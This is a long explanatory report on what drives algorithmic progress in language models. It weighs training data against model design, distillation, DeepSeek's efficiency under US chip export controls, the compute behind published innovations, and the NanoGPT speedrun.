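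Small errors in slope also change the estimate a lot. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent. When they held the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they didn't hold them fixed, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The wider range is too pessimistic because it includes lines that don't fit the team's own measurements, but even the narrower one covers almost two orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in nearly all these cases, so that conclusion is less sensitive to slope errors than the 3,360x figure.

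The slope itself may understate how well LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the training steps separately for each type of model, and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, but they took most of the other settings from a 2017 recipe. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. They note that SGD, an older training rule, long seemed much worse for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of its disadvantage.

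Another choice, limiting the models to 128 tokens at a time, probably favors the LSTM, because transformers are thought to benefit more from long passages. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs, but other studies have found that architecture hardly affects the slope.

Treating mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x gain may also be wrong. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grew with compute. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the total from 3,360x to nearly 12,000x and make an even larger share of it scale-dependent.

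The 3,360x figure does not include gains from better training data. This matters because, as Ho points out, models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent designs can't easily explain. Ho still accepts the paper's main criticism of his earlier work, and writes that much of the measured progress may have come from scaling up a few innovations.

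### Byrnes's reading and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He considers the transformer very important, but estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to perhaps 10x, or about 30 percent a year. His estimate excludes better data, longer passages, more efficient use of chips, and training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. Byrnes says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

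As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests cheaper hardware could account for 6x of this, better data for 8x, better learning methods for 5x and better use of the chips for 2.5x. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit, so they show only that a modest role for learning methods is possible.

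One reader replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six innovations, while DeepSeek-V3, its successor R1 and another Chinese model, Kimi K2, use many more. According to the reader, these include a compressed form of the transformer's memory, training that predicts several tokens at once, a much finer division into experts, and the Muon training rule, which alone may give a gain of about 2x. Gundlach answered that these later ideas are important, but that the paper stops at mid-2023 because its purpose was to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate. That justifies the paper's scope, but it doesn't justify applying the results to 2026. Byrnes first estimated the gain since 2018 at 3x to 5x, then raised the estimate to 10x after such comments.

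The same reader pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two families of public models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes replied that DeepMind's much larger collection of books could explain this as well as any secret method. Whatever the cause, the comparison supports Whitfill's objection. If an older model can be ten times as efficient as newer ones, a model's date is a poor guide to the quality of its methods.

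Another reply questioned whether Ho and colleagues had mistaken scaling for progress. Their data after 2018 include models with different amounts of compute in the same year, and similar amounts in different years. If later models had been no better at the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. This is a good objection to the simplest version of Byrnes's argument, in which a world with no new ideas after 2018 still appears to improve quickly. But compute and time rose together in the data, and the formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of compute and time.

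### Which improvements small experiments could find

Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent improvements may look modest in small tests, so researchers without much compute could miss them. This warning applies less to the transformer than to their other main example. The transformer was already far ahead at a loss it reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one of the GPUs that trained KataGo could in principle perform in about eight seconds. A researcher with very little compute for experiments could have seen that the transformer was better, but not that its advantage would grow to a factor in the hundreds.

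The Chinchilla correction was much harder to find. It makes little difference below 10²⁰ FLOP, and Kaplan's experiments were too small to show the error. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because the mistake had done developers little harm until then, and partly because finding it required many large training runs. Better thinking could have replaced some of that compute, since later researchers traced the error to specific choices in Kaplan's analysis, such as leaving some of the parameters out of the count, although they already knew there was an error to look for.

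Forethought argues that more compute also makes good ideas easier to recognize. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of a hundred at today's scale. Its inventors would then have needed less skill and less careful testing to notice the improvement.

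## Training data against model design, 2019–2025

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes the efficiency of language models almost entirely to changes in design, and its total excludes improvements in training data. Since 2019, though, data may have improved more than design has.

### Millidge's argument

Forecasters usually call any AI progress that doesn't come from compute "algorithmic progress". In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this name is misleading because much of that progress comes from better data. Millidge's main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data was larger and included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, similar to the material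 in the tests developers use to compare models.

Data chosen this way can raise test scores more than it raises general ability. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about old forum posts and web spam, which nobody measures. Researchers who compared 56 language models on two popular tests found some evidence of this. Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones with the same training compute, but the advantage disappeared after every model received the same extra training for those tests.

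Millidge wrote from experience and gave no measurements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls Millidge's argument the best one for the importance of data, but notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast software progress. Millidge also proposed testing the question directly by training an old and a new design on old and new data with the same compute.

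### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one public model recipe (an architecture and its training settings). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger, and its developers filtered it far more carefully.

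Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and training text. They repeated the runs behind their main curves with at least three random seeds, but ran each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset only once, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The datasets differed, so they couldn't compare the models by loss and instead used OLMES, a combined score from ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

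| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| New data, old recipe | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| New recipe, old data | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x |

Better data therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. Patel and Han also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across the grid. However, the yearly figures suggest that the gains are not independent in terms of compute, since independent gains would multiply to 44x and the combined gain is only about 15x. A developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about 1.25x from the 2025 recipe.

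Patel and Han warn against concluding that design hardly mattered. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 30,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. They argue that new designs were valuable mainly because they made such large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within the available memory and time, and small experiments don't measure that benefit.

Patel and Han's 3.7x measures refinements to the transformer, and it also leaves out the two scale-dependent changes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found most important. All seven recipes are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs had already happened. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for every recipe, which gave even the 2019 recipe the benefit of the 2022 Chinchilla correction.

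The gain from data could also change with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the most useful text, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering may hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. But old datasets also run out of text in larger runs. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply, but a run with ten times the compute would need more than OpenWebText contains.

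The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes program code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with English multiple-choice questions, and it might have helped more on a coding test. They didn't test synthetic data or text written by experts, and most of their datasets are selections from the same scrape of the web. They also studied only the main training run, although they attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning.

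### Distillation and the missing teacher

Training data can also come from another model, through distillation. In its strict form, a small "student" model learns to match the probability that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token, which is more informative than the single token that came next. Developers also use the term for training on text generated by another company's model.

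The usual accounting leaves out the teacher model's compute, and Nvidia's Minitron models show how much difference this makes. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues started with Nemotron-4, a 15.6-billion-parameter model, removed its least important parts and retrained the rest with the original model as the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter version needed 94 billion tokens of retraining, 40 times fewer than an earlier Nvidia model of similar size was trained on. It scored 63.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 54.7 for the earlier model and 66.6 for the teacher.

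But the teacher had trained on 8 trillion tokens. Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute saving at 1.8x for the whole family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. Both figures are correct. Nvidia already had the large model, so the smaller ones took little extra compute, but a developer without a teacher would have to train one first. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Even then, the advantage lasts only up to an amount of compute that depends on the student's size.

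Studies of software progress rarely correct for distillation, so some of the progress they measure is compute that developers used on teacher models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation can save several times the compute across a broad range of tests. This saving is one reason people cite distillation from American models to explain DeepSeek's efficiency. The saving can be far larger on a single test. Models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 needed several times less compute for graduate-level science questions and orders of magnitude less for a set of mathematics problems.

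Small student models still perform much worse than their teacher. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while its student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that distillation is also the main reason running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Distillation would not make the best models cheaper to train.

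### Compute and company skill in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from methods that particular companies keep to themselves. The three MIT researchers collected scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this formula:

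log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100 percent. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures each developer's advantage. Either term can be converted into compute. The period term rose by 0.69 from the first period to the last, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

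Compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, shared progress explains about 7 percent, and company effects explain 14 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Part of this comes from later fine-tuning, since many of the models are modified versions of the same 211 base models. Among models from major developers, compute explains 45 percent of the variation.

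Mertens and colleagues then compared the best models of the first and last periods. They also compared the first model to score at least 15 percent with the smallest model that later did so. The lower part of the table gives each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds.

| | At the frontier | Below the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) | Google's Flan UL2 (16.6%) |
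| Later model | GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
| Training compute | 5,000x more | 50x less |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company skill | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

By one measure in the study, compute accounts for more than the entire improvement at the frontier. By another, compute's share of the best model's score rose from 77 to 88 percent. Below the frontier, shared progress and company skill together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute.

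Both comparisons have serious problems. The compute for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and again found compute dominant. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they list at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the training compute of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures probably differ because the MIT formula counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. The formula attributes about 80 percent of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3 to compute with the higher figure, but about 30 percent with Epoch AI's figure and everything else unchanged.

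The 50-fold compute saving below the frontier is measured from Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which was distilled from a larger model. Minitron 4B's own training took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, but its teacher's took about 7.5 × 10²³. If the teacher's training is counted, reaching the 15 percent threshold took about six times as much compute as Flan UL2 had used, so the saving disappears. Nvidia and Microsoft also have the largest company effects, at about 60x relative to small developers. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic data. Some of this "secret sauce" is therefore access to larger models, which also took compute to train.

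The estimate of shared progress is also fragile. Nearly all of the 7.5x gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among major developers alone, the gain is about 2x and not statistically significant.

### Which data work automated researchers could do

Filtering training data takes mostly labor and many small experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could have found many past improvements by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports one such improvement, in which switching nanochat from one filtered dataset to another let it match GPT-2 in 27 percent less time.

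They then had AI agents look for a better way to select documents from the new dataset. An agent wrote a selection rule, trained four small models on the selected text, and used their scores to revise the rule. Each training run took about ten minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best rules beat three filtering methods designed by people, but so did choosing documents at random, probably because the dataset's creators had already filtered it. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, predicted unseen text slightly worse when trained on the rules' selections than when trained on a random selection. The best rule raised the average test score from 0.261 to 0.273, a difference no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs.

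A search of 200 rules took about 130 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as a full nanochat run. The agents could do the work, but their experiments used a lot of compute relative to the models involved, and there was little left to gain from this dataset.

Expert demonstrations mainly cost money. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. Patel and Greenblatt disagree about how much such data contributes to AI progress, and neither view is based on an experiment. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (Patel, 2026), Patel said that it underlies most of today's progress. Greenblatt has estimated that progress would slow by less than 25 percent if each AI company limited its spending on such data to about $100 million a year.

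Training environments are tasks that a model can attempt many times, with a program that scores each attempt. Building them is largely programming, so automated researchers could supply much of the labor. Training a model in them takes chips, because the model learns only by making many attempts. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel, who is at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that laboratories are intent on scaling up compute for this kind of training. Environments that teach AI research can be especially compute-intensive. In one of Greenblatt's examples, the task is to train a small language model on eight H100s, so every attempt includes its own training run.

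Synthetic data also takes compute, since a model has to generate it. The amount needed may grow as AI improves, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Past improvements mostly extracted good data that people had already produced. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, it will have to use scarce compute to think up better examples than any it has seen. Forethought expects this and other data problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

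## DeepSeek: research under a shortage of chips

US export controls have created something close to a natural experiment on what researchers can achieve with limited compute. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, and a year later the government banned that too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Both models performed nearly as well as the best American models.

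The DeepSeek case has no control group, since nobody can observe the same team with unlimited chips. The export controls also made advanced chips scarce rather than unavailable.

### What DeepSeek changed

V2, released in May 2024, reduced the memory a transformer needs while generating text. The model stores numbers for each earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and in long conversations these numbers fill the chip's memory. V2 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs, a method called multi-head latent attention. DeepSeek reported that this took 93 percent less memory than in its previous large model. The saving matters more for running a model than for pretraining it (the main training run, on a large body of text). It also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at each task.

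DeepSeek's V2 and V3 are mixture-of-experts models with many more, smaller experts than was usual. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) cites an early DeepSeek test in which a model of this type matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute. The two models were trained on different data, so the design may explain only part of the saving.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so this saves at most half of the multiplication time. Rounding errors can build up at this lower precision, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results more precisely. It reports that the loss in test runs stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers. A compute-equivalent gain counted in FLOP does not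 include this saving, because the number of operations stays the same.

For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and simple rules checked whether each final answer was right. Training then favored the attempts that scored above the group's average. Many older methods train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will do, but DeepSeek's doesn't need one. According to DeepSeek's report, an experimental version trained only this way improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a mathematics competition.

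Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimated how much extra pretraining compute would improve a model as much as such training does. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their test scores. From the curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9x the pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions. Across three tests and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The extra training probably added less than 20 percent to each model's training compute.

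Part of that gain shifts computation from training to use. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, and extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this longer thinking, so training and thinking contribute about 3x each. They couldn't make an estimate for DeepSeek because it had too few models to fit a curve. V3 had also learned partly from an early version of R1, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

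### What $5.6 million paid for

V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $5.6 million, the widely quoted figure. DeepSeek's report says this excludes earlier research and test runs. If final runs made up the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's total would have been roughly $25 million to $45 million, before salaries.

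Owning the chips costs far more than renting them for one run. Beliūnas (2026) reports that DeepSeek has 20,000 GPUs, a figure from a leaked recording of founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the recording is genuine, and it may have had fewer GPUs in 2024. Training V3 would occupy 20,000 chips of the same type for less than six days.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the better H100, 11 times as many as V3. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of parameters in use. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 10.9 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Meta had deliberately chosen a simple, dense design, so the comparison shows how much V3 saved relative to a cautious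 competitor. The best American methods may have been much closer to V3 in efficiency.

### How DeepSeek nearly caught up

One popular explanation is that scarcity forced DeepSeek to be inventive. Scarcity clearly influenced what the company worked on, since compressed memory and 8-bit numbers let a team do more with the same chips. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says American companies haven't developed the same skill at cutting costs because they don't have to.

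But DeepSeek didn't invent most of the methods it used, and it built on experiments run on other companies' chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 17 of V3's pretraining methods to the papers that introduced them, and only five came from DeepSeek. Two of those five tested or adapted American ideas. One of the two was multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once. The experiments in Meta's paper on it used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, more than those in any other paper in Barnett's catalog. DeepSeek then developed its own version with less than half as much compute.

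Ordinary software progress also explains a good deal. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by outside estimates. R1 was a better model and took about a fifth of that, including the training of V3 beneath it. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed falls about sevenfold in 21 months, so R1's result needs no special explanation. Followers may also improve faster than leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organization, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. The 60x figure depends on subjective weights, and even that rate would reduce the compute needed only about 5.5-fold in the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3. Meta's choice of a dense model is a better explanation of the 11-fold gap in compute between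 the two.

The contribution of other companies' models is the hardest to measure. DeepSeek could have trained on their output, and estimates of DeepSeek's compute usually leave out the compute used to build those models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made it harder to copy R1's main ability directly from o1. But o1 had shown four months before R1 that the approach worked, and a team that knows an approach works can skip much of the search for one.

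Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for copying. It reports a view in the Chinese industry that progress slowed after American companies hid their models' reasoning and took other steps against distillation. This is opinion, and Chinese companies were also short of chips at the time. Shared methods and ordinary progress seem to explain most of V3's efficiency, while scarcity explains why DeepSeek applied those methods so thoroughly. Copying may have mattered more for the quality of the model's answers.

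### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek has continued to economize. V4.1-Flash, which it released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters but uses about 8 billion per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. It stores about 890 bytes for each token of text, compared with roughly 70,000 for V3. Huxiu reports that an October update cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 and raised the model's score on a coding test from 74.2 to 77.0 percent. The update brought no clear gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Ferreira (2026) notes in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* that the model is still prone to making things up.

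Most estimates of the gap to the frontier describe Chinese companies as a group. Huxiu reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the gap to about three months in mid-2026, and that the gap has since widened to 6 to 12 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. K3 is weak evidence that ingenuity can overcome a chip shortage, because Moonshot reportedly does about 70 percent of its frontier pretraining on advanced Nvidia chips rented abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new US rules will also restrict Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers.

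In leaked remarks, Liang said that China was 6 to 18 months behind the US in AI and attributed the gap to compute, not talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. He went further in the minutes seen by Yicai Global (*DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*), saying that differences in talent, models and applications all "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was raising money at the time and TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists more compute among the main uses of the funds. But he had expressed a similar view in an earlier interview, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, in which he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the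 problem".

Liang also told the investors that exploratory research needs very few chips, and that "what it needs is ideas". This can be consistent with the complaint about compute if finding ideas takes few chips but turning them into a large model takes many. In The Low Down's transcript, Liang also says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling training data, and that time limited this work more than money or chips did.

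DeepSeek plans to ease its shortage with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip. Huxiu cites reports that DeepSeek intends to buy at least 160,000 of them and start pretraining on them as early as the end of 2026. Each has about 22 percent of the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B200, so the whole order would equal about 35,000 B200s on paper. In practice it would probably deliver less. In DeepSeek's tests, combining the results of experts became about 20 percent slower when the experts were spread over 128 chips instead of 8. Larger clusters also break down more often. At the reliability Huawei advertises, a cluster of 16,000 chips would fail about every 19 hours. Delivery should take at least 18 months, and the shortage is already affecting DeepSeek's users. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's chat service began limiting conversations on November 15, and that new models from Chinese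 laboratories are arriving more slowly.

### How much compute the ideas took

Barnett tested whether ideas like DeepSeek's require a lot of compute to find. Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in V3 or Meta's Llama 3 and, for each one, added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The table gives a selection.

| Innovation | Developer | Year | Compute in the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
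|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention (faster attention on GPUs) | Stanford | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit training (FP8-LM) | Microsoft | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Many small experts | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

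Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a model to check that it still learned well. But the inventors often needed many chips at once to test the method at full size.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute would not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods. About half of the innovations studied used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett therefore expects export controls to have little effect on the pace of algorithmic progress in China. DeepSeek's five contributions together used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 percent of the compute used to train R1.

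The figure of one half is misleading about recent research. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and all eight of the innovations from 2024 used more than that. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5x a year (95 percent interval 1.9x to 3.4x). If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The growth could mean that the easy ideas have run out, or that researchers run bigger experiments when they have more chips. Barnett points out that scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner.

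The same growth rate is more encouraging when compared with the compute used in frontier training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year. The published experiments behind new ideas have therefore become smaller relative to the largest models. This is evidence against the view that an informative experiment must always use a fixed share of the newest run's compute.

All these totals leave out failed experiments, and most leave out later tests at large scale. Both omissions could be large. The catalog covers only pretraining methods in open models, so it excludes R1's reinforcement learning and the private research of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also counts every innovation equally, so a minor change to how text is split into tokens counts as much as the transformer. If the few most important ideas were also the ones that needed the most compute, a compute limit that still allowed half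 of the listed innovations could prevent most of the progress.

### Do the most valuable ideas need the most compute?

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, sorted innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, whose benefit depends on scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention, in which each token refers back to only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimated gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention. The compute-independent methods gave smaller gains, such as 1.7x for rotary encoding.

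They then tested six methods and combinations on small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Predicted type | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares stored numbers to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
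| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The dependent methods did improve with size, as predicted. But the gain from the independent methods fell by almost half when the model only doubled in size, so they don't look independent of compute. The table also wrongly lists the dependent methods' gains at the larger size as below 1x. Both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model there, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1x. Correcting this would strengthen the case that they improve with scale. Two sizes so close together, in runs too short to finish training, are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The team lacked the resources to test mixture-of-experts.

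In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, goes further, concluding that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain. Josephson doesn't show the calculation behind this share. Multiplying the paper's estimates and measuring shares on a logarithmic scale gives 86 to 89 percent. That fits the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that scale-dependent changes could account for most of the progress.

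The transformer is most valuable at large scale, but discovering it took little compute. The estimate of 20x to 50x comes from the original 2017 paper, whose experiments used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. By Barnett's figures, DeepSeek used about 3,900 times as much compute to develop multi-head latent attention, a far less important idea. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that their categories describe the scale at which a method is most useful, and that researchers often first find compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

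Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected to Josephson's conclusion on similar grounds. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale. DeepSeek's work fits both descriptions, since its experiments on small experts and compressed memory each used only 3 or 4 percent of R1's training compute but more than 50 times the compute used to train GPT-2.

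## The NanoGPT speedrun and small-scale tests of automated researchers

The published experiments behind two of DeepSeek's main ideas used more than 10²³ FLOP each. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, a full training run now takes less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Volunteers can therefore try almost any idea, and their progress depends mostly on their time and skill. Since 2025, researchers have used the contest to test how well AI agents do research on their own.

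### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses the same dataset and eight H100 chips. They may change the model's design, the training method and the code, and the fastest time wins. The table lists some of the records, including the largest single improvements and the latest record.

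| Date | Record | Main change | Cut from previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Andrej Karpathy's starting program | – |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better-tuned training steps and rotary encoding | 30% |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters | 21% |
| October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several small changes to the network | 32% |
| November 2024 | 8.2 minutes | New connections that skip layers, and other small changes | 24% |
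| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Much longer passages and a more flexible form of attention | 30% |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | Many smaller changes | – |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many smaller changes | – |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Many smaller changes | – |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | An AI-assisted improvement by the company Recursive | 3% |

The record time halved about every two months until January 2025 and has halved about every 14 months since. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then started falling again through changes that mostly hadn't appeared elsewhere. Backlist, a collection of posts about AI, included the announcement of the June 2026 record.

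Progress looks steadier when measured against labor. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated how many hours the volunteers had worked. It interviewed two prolific contributors and used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from its code. The model's estimates were too low on six records for which contributors gave their own figures, so METR raised all the model's estimates by 58 percent. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

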